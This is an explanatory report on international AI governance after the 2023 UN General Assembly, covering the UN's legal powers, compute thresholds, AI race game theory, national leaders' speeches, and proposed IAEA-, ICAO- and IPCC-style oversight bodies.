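# International coordination on AI governance since the 2023 UN General Assembly: the proposed oversight institutions and what became of them

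## International institutions and AI before September 2023

International AI governance consists of the agreements, standards and organisations that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence together. A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, but people in nearly every country use them and are affected by them. At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023, national leaders called for joint action on the risks, and several asked for a new international body. At the time, no international organisation had the authority to inspect an AI developer, license a model or penalise a state for what its companies built.

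International bodies had begun non-binding work on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, had published AI principles and ran a policy observatory. UNESCO's member states had agreed recommendations on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the parties to a convention on conventional weapons had agreed guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the UNESCO and weapons texts "entry points" in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, found early attempts at standards but little oversight or certification.

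### Frontier AI and how to measure it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The frontier moves as the technology improves, so any definition needs a test that moves with it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defined frontier models as those that could have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions it proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed numerical threshold.

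For a numerical threshold, legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it before training starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two main legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶.

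Such thresholds quickly become outdated. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the European figure, and that this amount grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow thirtyfold in under three years. The compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance also falls roughly tenfold every two years, according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. A fixed threshold therefore includes more and more models that have fallen behind the frontier, and it misses models trained with less compute that match what once counted as dangerous.

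### What the UN can do in law

Binding rules create legal duties for the states that accept them, while non-binding texts can influence conduct without creating such duties. The UN's power to adopt either kind depends on which organ acts, because the UN Charter gives its organs very different powers.

The General Assembly includes every member state, with one vote each. It may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations (Article 10). A resolution asking states to test frontier models before release would not legally bind even the states that voted for it. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, sets each member's share (Article 17) and may create subsidiary organs (Article 22). It can therefore set up and fund a panel of AI experts without ratification by national parliaments, but it cannot give that panel a right to enter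 a company's data centre.

All UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions (Article 25). If the Council determines that something threatens the peace, it can order states to cut economic relations and communications, or authorise force (Articles 39 to 42). In principle, it could therefore declare a particular AI project a threat and order a halt. But a substantive decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members and the agreement of all five permanent members, who include the United States and China. Either country could veto enforcement measures against itself, because the Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain covers votes on peaceful settlement but not on enforcement. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can put AI on the agenda even if a permanent member objects.

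The Secretary-General heads the UN's administration but has no vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council. He reports to the Assembly each year and, under Article 99 of the UN Charter, may bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. His influence over AI comes from convening experts and putting proposals to governments.

Unlike anything these organs issue, a treaty is a text that states negotiate, sign, and then ratify through their own constitutional procedures. The Charter took effect only after the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. A treaty can give inspectors rights that no Assembly resolution could, but it binds only the states that join. A frontier AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out most of the developers it was meant to cover, though an Assembly resolution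 would be addressed to all states but oblige none of them.

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review of forty-nine proposals for new bodies, argues that weaker instruments are useful because informal norms can fill part of the gap when talks on a stricter regime stall, and states sometimes adopt them.

### What an international body could do

An oversight body is an institution that sets standards for AI developers or states, checks whether they meet them, or does both. Many of the bodies proposed for AI would do neither. Ho and colleagues list eight possible functions, from building scientific consensus to controlling the inputs of AI development. Five broader categories are enough to compare the proposals.

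| Function | What the body would do | Efforts under way in 2023 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing science | Establish what experts agree on about capabilities, risks and remedies | OECD, G7, Global Partnership on AI, International Telecommunication Union | Thin research on advanced AI; political pressure |
| Setting standards | Write norms for building and releasing models, and help states apply them | The technical standards bodies ISO and IEC | Risks change faster than rules |
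| Checking compliance | Audit and evaluate developers; issue certificates or licences | None | Persuading states to take part |
| Enforcing | Penalise breaches, or cut off inputs such as advanced chips | US, Japanese and Dutch export controls on sales to China | Most inputs also have harmless uses |
| Sharing benefits | Give more countries access to models, computing power and training | Little | The same systems can do harm; many countries lack infrastructure |

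The fourth row fits the table only loosely, since the export controls were national measures by three governments and enforced no international agreement. They belong there because they show that states could already restrict a physical input to AI. Ho and colleagues also consider joint safety research and joint development of frontier systems, which would make the institution more a laboratory than a regulator.

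Governments accept some of these functions much more readily than others. The United Nations Advisory Body, a group of experts that Guterres appointed in October 2023, ranked the functions by institutional "hardness", from scientific consensus at the soft end to compliance and accountability at the hard end. Its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, relayed two objections to the hard end from people the body had consulted. They said that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations to monitor and enforce, and that nobody had yet made the case for applying such functions to AI as a technology. The first objection is a legal point that is hard to dispute, but the second depends on a judgement about evidence, which can change. Some of those consulted disagreed with the objections and asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth".

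### Why one state's rules may not suffice

States could instead regulate their own companies, and large states could rely on their rules spreading to other countries. *International AI Institutions* treats this as a serious option. Export controls work at choke points in the chip supply chain, and product rules in a big market can become the norm elsewhere, which scholars of EU regulation call the Brussels effect.

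National rules are less effective when the harm starts in another country. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a hospital in a third. Ho and colleagues argue that such access to foreign models may make national regulation ineffective even within the country that adopts it. Guterres said that, unlike nuclear material and chemical agents, AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace".

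A company that dislikes one country's rules can also release its models from another country or keep them out of the stricter market. This threat is probably weaker for frontier AI than for ordinary software, because frontier developers depend on huge data centres and scarce staff, which are concentrated in a few places. That concentration also leaves most states with no frontier developer under their jurisdiction, and the Advisory Body observed that leading companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone.

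The hardest obstacle is rivalry, which a simple game can illustrate. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race. If both restrain them, each state scores 4. Before accounting for danger, a state that races alone scores 8 and its rival 2, while two racing states score 6 each because both get the technology sooner. Both states then lose points for the expected harm from a disaster (its severity times its probability), whoever causes it. This loss is 2 if one state races and 3 if both do, assuming the first racer creates most of the danger. The numbers are illustrative, and State A's score comes first.

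| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **State A races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 3 each when they could have had 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, classifies races for AI capability as examples of it.

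But the result depends on the size of the danger. The next table varies the expected loss when one state races and keeps everything else the same. As before, the loss is 50% larger when both race. An outcome is stable if neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

| Expected loss if one state races | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
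| 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Both race |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Both race |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | −3 | −4 | Both restrain, or both race |
| 10 | 4 | −2 | −9 | −8 | Both restrain |

Without danger there is no dilemma, because racing leaves both states better off. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind. Joint safety gave a higher payoff than joint racing only once the maximum risk of disaster passed about 13 per cent, and even then the unsafe choice stayed tempting in every round. In the table, a state no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival once the loss exceeds 4, and no longer gains by racing against a racing rival once it exceeds 8. Between those values, each state prefers to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on trust.

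*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds these zones in a fuller model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when it is doubtful that anyone can build such a system, and harder when the rivals are nearly equal. The model also allows a case that the tables above leave out, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. It assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing, a figure inferred from surveys of researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

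*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model with two firms as the players. The firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either can happen. The model also lets each firm hide its newest capabilities for a time. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts and makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China.

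*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five conditions that favour cooperation between AI companies, and each has a counterpart in the tables: high trust that the other side will restrain itself, a large shared gain from restraint, a small loss from restraining alone, a small advantage from racing alone, and a bad result for everyone if all race. An international body could help bring about several of these conditions. In the first table, if racing were sure to bring a penalty of more than 2, each state would do better to restrain itself when its rival did. If the penalty were more than 3, it would do better to restrain itself even when its rival raced. Inspections without penalties would achieve nothing in that table, because each state races even when it is sure that the other will not. Inspections alone could be enough at a loss of 6, because each state then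 lacks only confidence in the other. So whether an AI agency needs enforcement powers or only good inspectors depends partly on how dangerous governments think the race is.

### January to August 2023

In early 2023 few governments had a settled view on international AI governance. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within weeks it had made the technology familiar to the public. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. That spring three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

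The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, discussed AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that the leaders would set up a working group on issues from copyright to disinformation. This became the Hiroshima AI Process. On 7 September, the G7's digital ministers endorsed an OECD report on the main risks and opportunities of generative AI, which produces text and images. China, one of the two countries that mattered most, was not a G7 member and was therefore left out of the process.

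On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors from Chinese universities. For governments, the new element was the support of the companies' own heads, though Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement proposed no law or institution, which probably helped so many people agree on it.

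The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July, at Britain's initiative. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* reports that China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Guterres told the Council that AI would be hard to govern, partly because powerful models were already in public hands and partly because private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity, suggested the nuclear, civil aviation and climate bodies as possible models, and announced that he would convene an advisory board on the options.

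The Council took no decision on AI that day. The next large gathering was the General Debate, the yearly week of speeches by national leaders and ministers at the General Assembly. Three speakers mentioned AI there in 2017. In September 2023, the news agency AP counted more than twenty who did.

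## What national leaders asked for in September 2023

The 2023 General Debate ran from 19 to 26 September. The debate ends without a vote, so a leader can call for a new institution without having to design it, fund it or persuade anyone else to join. *AI at UNGA78*, a summary by the digital policy site Digital Watch, lists 39 speakers who mentioned AI. It omits the speakers from China and Indonesia, who both raised the subject, and those from Namibia and East Timor, whom AP included in its own, lower count. Adding these four gives at least 43 speakers, 40 of whom represented UN member states, about a fifth of the membership.

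Many of the 43 speakers devoted only one sentence to AI. Canada's ambassador listed it among his country's worries, along with foreign interference and misinformation. Britain's deputy prime minister spent nearly his whole speech on it.

### Calls for a new organisation

Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly*, opened the week by warning that generative AI might lead "into more danger than we can control". He also described harms that were already present, including mass surveillance, a digital divide that was worsening inequality, and the spread of hate speech and disinformation through AI on social media.

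He was careful about institutions, saying that some people had called for "a new global entity on AI" that could give member states information and expertise. He offered the same three models as in July: the climate panel, which assesses science; the civil aviation organisation, which sets standards; and the nuclear agency, which sends inspectors. An entity that only supplied information and expertise would resemble the climate panel.

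Guterres said that the UN would host talks on the entity if member states wanted them, but he did not ask for it himself. He could appoint the Advisory Body on his own authority, and he promised recommendations from it by the end of the year, a schedule that AP called "warp speed, by U.N. standards". He also urged governments to agree on a Global Digital Compact, a text on digital technology in general that the UN was preparing for a summit in 2024.

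The president of South Korea, the prime minister of Spain and the representative of the Holy See went further and backed a new organisation, though they had quite different organisations in mind.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said he had proposed an organisation under the UN to "discuss and set forth rules regarding digital ethics" (UN English translation). His main fear was fake news, which he said would endanger freedom and the market economy if governments failed to curb it. He said South Korea would host a Global AI Forum to support the creation of the organisation and would soon introduce a "Digital Bill of Rights". The Korea Times (2023) reported the speech as a call for a UN body "to regulate the digital sphere". That is stronger than what Yoon said, because he did not ask for the body to have any power to apply its rules.

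Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, offered to host the headquarters of an international AI agency. No such agency existed, and no state had proposed a treaty to create one, although the Spanish-language news site Monitoreamos referred to it as "la futura Agencia Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial" ("the future International Artificial Intelligence Agency"). Sánchez did not explain what the agency would do. He also promised resources and know-how to the Secretary-General's technology envoy, a smaller offer that Spain could fulfil by itself.

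The Holy See, an observer with no vote in the Assembly, was the most specific about purpose. *Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher* (Gallagher, 2023) supported an "International Organization for Artificial Intelligence" to help countries exchange scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. The organization would have no policing role. The proposal was in slight tension with an earlier passage, which said that UN reform should start with making existing bodies more efficient and not with multiplying "meetings, speeches, structures or institutions".

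Gallagher was much firmer about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to govern these weapons, and a moratorium on them until the negotiations ended.

### The United States, China and Britain

Neither of the two countries with the leading developers asked for a new organisation. US President Joe Biden, in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), said that his government was working with other leaders on rules to make AI systems "safe before they are released to the public". This would have been one of the week's most demanding ideas if it were a binding international rule, because someone would have to test each model before release and have the power to block it. But Biden presented it as work already under way and did not ask the Assembly to do anything about it.

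Biden also promised to work on AI through the UN and other international bodies, and directly with other leaders, "including our competitors". That wording allowed for cooperation with China without naming it. Later in the speech, he said that the United States and China should cooperate where progress depended on both of them, and gave climate change as his example.

In *Build a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind*, China's vice-president, Han Zheng (2023), said China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for creating a widely accepted framework, standards and norms for AI, "with full respect for the governance principles and practices of all countries". This was his only sentence on AI, and it came at the end of a passage on arms control.

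Making the UN the main channel would give it more weight than the G7 or any other group of rich democracies, which suits a country outside those groups. But a promise to respect every country's own practices would give any government an argument against outside inspection. Han's position was therefore compatible with a large UN role in writing norms and almost none in checking whether countries followed them.

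Britain spoke about AI at the greatest length and expressed the most concern about frontier AI. Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, sorted the main risks into misuse (people using a system to do harm), misadventure (accidents) and misalignment (a system pursuing aims that conflict with what people want). He warned that AI could undermine defences against biological threats, make cyber attacks easier, and lead to "losing control of the machines themselves". In response to anyone who thought this was science fiction, he quoted the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

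Dowden rejected that spring's calls for a pause in AI development, saying, "I do not believe we can hold back the tide." He proposed that governments write their rules while companies were building their models. He also said that companies "must not mark their own homework", so someone else would have to examine the models.

Dowden had a national body in mind for that job, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. It had been set up to do external red-teaming, in which testers outside the company try to make a model behave dangerously. He hoped it would become a permanent institution with "an international offer", and he thought it important to build such capacity in liberal democracies. An agency report in The Independent described the speech as a British pitch for leadership. Britain would also host a summit at Bletchley Park in November to reach a common understanding of the most extreme risks.

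Dowden said that AI needed a "new form of multilateralism", because technology companies could have as much influence as countries. In the speech, this amounted to more frequent meetings that included companies and researchers, not a new institution. Dowden listed the places where Britain would work with "like-minded allies": the UN, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD. Of these, China belonged only to the UN. So the three permanent members of the Security Council that spoke about AI already disagreed about where to hold talks, although no one had yet proposed what an agreement should contain.

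### Rules, dialogue and a share of the benefits

Most other speakers asked for principles or unspecified rules. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, feared that machines would replace human intellect as they had replaced physical labour, and that power and wealth would end up in a few hands. She wanted "global governance mechanisms" to keep the technology within ethical limits, an idea she called algorethics and planned to put at the centre of Italy's G7 presidency in 2024. Nepal's prime minister, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, said that the absence of international governance demanded "multilateral regulation", but did not say who would regulate.

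Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave a more technical speech than most. He expected AI agents that could negotiate and make transactions with people and with one another. He worried most about military uses. According to a United Nations summary of the speech, he warned that fast AI-enabled weapons would leave leaders much less time to decide, and that humans might not always be in "the firing loop". He asked for an inclusive dialogue at the UN on oversight of such weapons and precautions against miscalculation. He cited the UN's working group on digital security, which Singapore chaired, as an encouraging precedent.

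Several poorer countries put access first. Indonesia's foreign minister said that developing countries needed safe digital technology, including AI, for their growth. Nicaragua's foreign minister, Denis Moncada, objected to the name "artificial intelligence" because human intelligence had produced it. He demanded full participation for the peoples whose blood and resources, he said, had made such advances possible. He also compared the technology, in the wrong hands, to weapons of mass destruction.

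The table sorts the requests by the five functions an international body might perform. It leaves out the separate demands to ban or limit autonomous weapons.

| Function | Who asked | What they wanted | A new body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing science | UN Secretary-General | Information and expertise for member states | Perhaps, if states chose one |
| Assessing science | Britain | A summit to agree on the most extreme risks | No |
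| Setting standards | South Korea | Rules on digital ethics | Yes, under the UN |
| Setting standards | China | A framework, standards and norms, with the UN as main channel | None mentioned |
| Setting standards | Nepal, Barbados, Venezuela | Regulation, with no details | None mentioned |
| Checking compliance | Britain, in part | Outside tests of frontier models by a national taskforce, with help for other countries | No |
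| Enforcing | Nobody | | |
| Sharing benefits | Holy See | Exchange of scientific and technological information | Yes |
| Sharing benefits | Nicaragua, Indonesia, Germany | Wider access for poorer countries or a share in the gains | None mentioned |
| Not stated | Spain | The headquarters of an AI agency | Yes |
| Cooperation, dialogue or principles only | United States, Israel, Italy, Singapore, Malta, Monaco, Chile, Slovenia | Joint action, ethical limits or respect for human rights | No |

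Including Britain in the compliance row is generous. Britain's taskforce could find out whether a model was dangerous, but companies submitted to its tests voluntarily, and there was no international standard that a model could fail. Digital Watch's list also contains no requests for international inspections, licences or limits on training.

### Which dangers leaders had in mind

The speeches mixed several fears that call for different remedies. Only Dowden and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke plainly about people losing control of AI systems. Digital Watch's *Imagine world of AI* quotes Netanyahu's list of perils, which begins with damage to democracy, jobs and security, goes on to wars driven by AI, and ends with the threat that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". According to Jewish News' *Netanyahu touts prospects for deals with Saudi Arabia and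 even the Palestinians*, he was repeating arguments from a conversation with Elon Musk.

Other remarks may express the same fear, but they are ambiguous. Biden wanted people to govern AI "not the other way around", which may have referred to loss of control or may have been only rhetoric. Prince Albert II of Monaco placed AI among "existential threats", but his examples were cyber attacks on hospitals and weapons that decide whom to kill. Guterres's mention of a Rubicon came in a passage about threats to human rights.

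Weapons drew much wider concern. Digital Watch lists nine of its 39 speakers under international security, and leaders were most willing to ask for law on this subject. Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, worried that criminal gangs would get hold of autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action* reports that he urged states to ban them in a binding agreement by 2026. Costa Rica announced a General Assembly resolution on the subject with Austria and Mexico. Diplomats had been discussing these weapons for years, so the speakers had existing proposals to support, while they had almost nothing comparable for frontier AI.

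Disinformation was a common worry too, but leaders disagreed about whom it threatened. Yoon and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, feared for democracy. Iceland's foreign minister said that freedom of expression belonged to human beings, not bots. Venezuela's foreign minister also wanted regulation, and said that his country could not accept the use of new technologies to destabilise "legitimate governments". A UN rule against AI-made falsehoods would have satisfied all of them in principle, but they would have disagreed about who should judge what was false.

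Some leaders were concerned about inequality, which would need a different response. Meloni feared mass unemployment in a world where a few people held the wealth, while Indonesia and Nicaragua feared being left without the technology at all. A strict licensing system for frontier models might reduce the risk of losing control of AI but worsen this lack of access, since fewer companies and countries would be able to build or use the models.

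The leaders who most clearly feared loss of control did not ask for a new organisation. Netanyahu wanted the leading nations, "however competitive", to act quickly and together, but named no institution to help them do so. Dowden offered a summit and a British testing team. The proposals for new organisations came from Yoon, who was thinking about fake news and digital ethics, from Gallagher, who wanted to spread knowledge, and from Sánchez, who spoke of a digital transition centred on people and their rights. The two groups therefore did not form a coalition for an agency to control dangerous AI.

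One possible explanation is that Britain and Israel hoped to be among the countries that built the technology. Dowden boasted of Britain's frontier companies and its investment in generative AI, and Netanyahu said that Israel was already one of the "handful of nations" that would lead. A government in that position may prefer to settle matters with the other leading countries. But this is not a full explanation, because South Korea has a large technology industry and still wanted a UN body.

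### How much support there was

The week can partly be read as a sign of surprisingly strong support among governments for taking the risks of AI seriously. At least 43 speakers mentioned AI in 2023, up from three in 2017. The content of some speeches also supports this reading. A year earlier, few people would have expected a British deputy prime minister to warn the General Assembly about misaligned machines.

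Only eight of the 43 speakers asked for or offered anything specific, meaning a named institution, meeting or legal text beyond work already under way. Guterres qualifies for his Advisory Body, Dowden for his summit and taskforce, Yoon for his organisation and forum, Sánchez for his agency and Gallagher for his organisation. The other three, from Antigua and Barbuda, Austria and Costa Rica, made proposals about autonomous weapons only. Some cases are borderline, such as New Zealand and the Philippines, which wanted international limits on such weapons but are not counted because they named no particular text. Even a looser count would leave most speakers with no proposal.

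AI was not at the centre of the week either. The United Nations' round-up of the session, *Secretary-General Urges Statesmanship to End Geopolitical Deadlock*, listed the climate, humanitarian needs and an arms race in its headline. Mottley said from the podium that AI was not an immediate concern for many people because the climate crisis was using up all the oxygen. But digital technology led the UN's daily summary on 22 September, when Britain, Israel, Malta and Singapore all spoke.

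Malta's prime minister, Robert Abela, asked leaders to use AI for the public good, but his tone can sound dismissive and obscure that request. In *Speech by Prime Minister of Malta Robert Abela*, Abela (2023) complained of "lurid media headlines" about machines taking over, described six public-sector AI projects in Malta, and told leaders not to fear AI "as a coming catastrophe". MaltaToday's *Malta calls on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine* summed up the passage under a heading about him encouraging UN leaders not to fear AI.

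But Abela also said, "To make AI a global good, we need global action." He said that no country could do enough alone, least of all a small one, that failing to work together was not an option, and that a good outcome depended on leaders taking the right decisions. Abela and Netanyahu asked governments to do almost the same thing, although Abela mocked the idea of machines taking over and Netanyahu warned the Assembly about it. A government can want common rules for AI because of scams, jobs or trade without believing that the technology might escape human control.

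Panel discussions around New York that week produced more detailed ideas than the speeches did. AP reported suggestions for global minimum standards, registries of AI systems, certification, and a "rapid-response mechanism" for emergencies. Some of these would have given an international body a substantial role in compliance. At one discussion, Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, said the biggest question for countries like his was whether they could use AI to lift their economies at the same pace as the West. In his view, the West was leading even the conversation about governance.

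## Proposals for an agency that inspects or certifies

None of the leaders who asked for a new organisation in September 2023 explained how it would check compliance with its rules. Researchers and one AI company had already published more detailed designs. Most of these copy one of the bodies Guterres had offered as models: the nuclear agency, the civil aviation organisation or the climate panel. The three have very different powers, so a proposed agency's powers depend heavily on which one it copies.

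### How the nuclear, aviation and climate bodies work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. It can inspect because states have signed binding safeguards agreements with it. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions.

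The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives states a practical reason to accept inspectors, because it limits the nuclear material and processing equipment that can be exported to states outside the safeguards system. It requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The inspectors' powers grew slowly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

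The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aviation and audits governments, not airlines. Its auditors examine a country's aviation laws, how it licenses crews and whether it can fix safety problems, and ICAO publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that national regulators enforce ICAO's standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of them, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, and China and the European Union have related rules. ICAO also helps countries improve. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from four other countries went there to train its staff.

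The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has no power over anyone's conduct. Member governments nominate experts, who assess published research. Government representatives then go through the key documents line by line with the scientists and approve them by consensus, but they cannot make changes that contradict the underlying report. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. The procedure is slow, but a government that has approved every line of a summary will find it awkward to reject the findings later.

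### OpenAI's proposal and what followed

The best-known early proposal for an AI agency was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They called for an international authority over every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Tracking the use of chips and energy would help it find these projects.

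The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. The founders suggested that, before the agency existed, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the measures it might one day require, and individual countries could then make those measures compulsory. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the annual growth of frontier capabilities, with the agency's backing. This would be a stronger restraint than inspection, since a company that passed every inspection could otherwise advance as fast as it liked.

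OpenAI's proposal was under a thousand words long and left out most of the hard parts, including who would run the agency, how anyone would measure yearly growth in capability, and what would happen to a country that refused to join. It also exempted models well below the threshold from licences and audits. OpenAI considered the risks of the systems of the day comparable to those of other internet technologies. Its future products would therefore have come under this strict oversight, but the ones it was already selling would not.

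Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Altman again suggested a body like the IAEA at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In July he wrote in the Financial Times that the United States should lead an international forum of government representatives and independent technical experts. The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Offering technology to those who follow the rules resembles the bargain behind the IAEA. American leadership would probably make the forum easier to start but harder for China to join.

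OpenAI published a similar plan under its own name that September. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international frontier standards, and for common ways to measure models and report incidents, again with the United States in the lead.

Altman spoke more frankly about the obstacles at a staff meeting in October 2026. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in The Information, lists three routes he described: an agency like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop its rivals. He preferred the agency and rejected the third route. But, like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, he also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for others to agree.

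Huxiu also describes a smaller body, a frontier AI standards organisation that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic planned to launch themselves in late 2026 or early 2027. The companies disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave the tests to third parties. OpenAI has promised to work on such industry standards "with or without government support", and to argue internationally for shared ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

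On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also proposes that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because the rule would be a real limit if someone outside the company could decide that the safeguards were insufficient. The agency proposed in 2023 could have made that decision.

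### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, twelve researchers including two Microsoft employees, proposed an International AI Organization, modeled mainly on the aviation body, that would certify states. It would cover only civilian AI because, they argued, private firms build most frontier systems and military agreements take much longer to reach.

Governments would first agree on minimum standards, which each state would then write into its own law. The proposal sketches three kinds of licence for doing this. A developer would need one for any model above a set amount of training compute, and would have to tell its national regulator in advance about the data, training method and hardware. A second would license the firm itself, depending on its security and past conduct. A third would be required for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which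 could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The example threshold for models was 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2026 use about 300 times as much, so regulators would have had to raise the threshold repeatedly, as the proposal expected.

Next, the organisation would audit each state, checking whether its law contained the standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, provides a precedent for the second check by assessing countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as on the text of their laws.

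Certified states would then use trade to pressure the rest. They would refuse to import AI products, and other goods made using AI, if any of the AI came from an uncertified state. They could also stop selling advanced chips to such states.

This design keeps foreign inspectors away from the most sensitive sites. American and Chinese officials would each examine their own country's companies, and the international auditors would examine the officials' work. A state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, though the state would still have to impose any penalties.

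Suppose State X has one AI developer, which earns $10 billion a year, $6 billion of it from certified states. Auditors discover that X's regulator approved a model without looking at its safety tests, and the organisation withdraws X's certificate. The developer loses the $6 billion in annual sales and can no longer buy chips from certified states for its next data centre. A carmaker in X also loses export markets, because its engineers used the model to design parts. If a competent regulator would cost $200 million a year, X has a strong reason to pay for one, pass a new audit and get the certificate back.

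All this assumes that the other states cut off trade with X. Each loses some trade by doing so and might prefer to leave it to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version, in which a state must apply the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. The table shows how the choice might look to two members, Y and Z, using invented figures in billions of dollars of trade a year.

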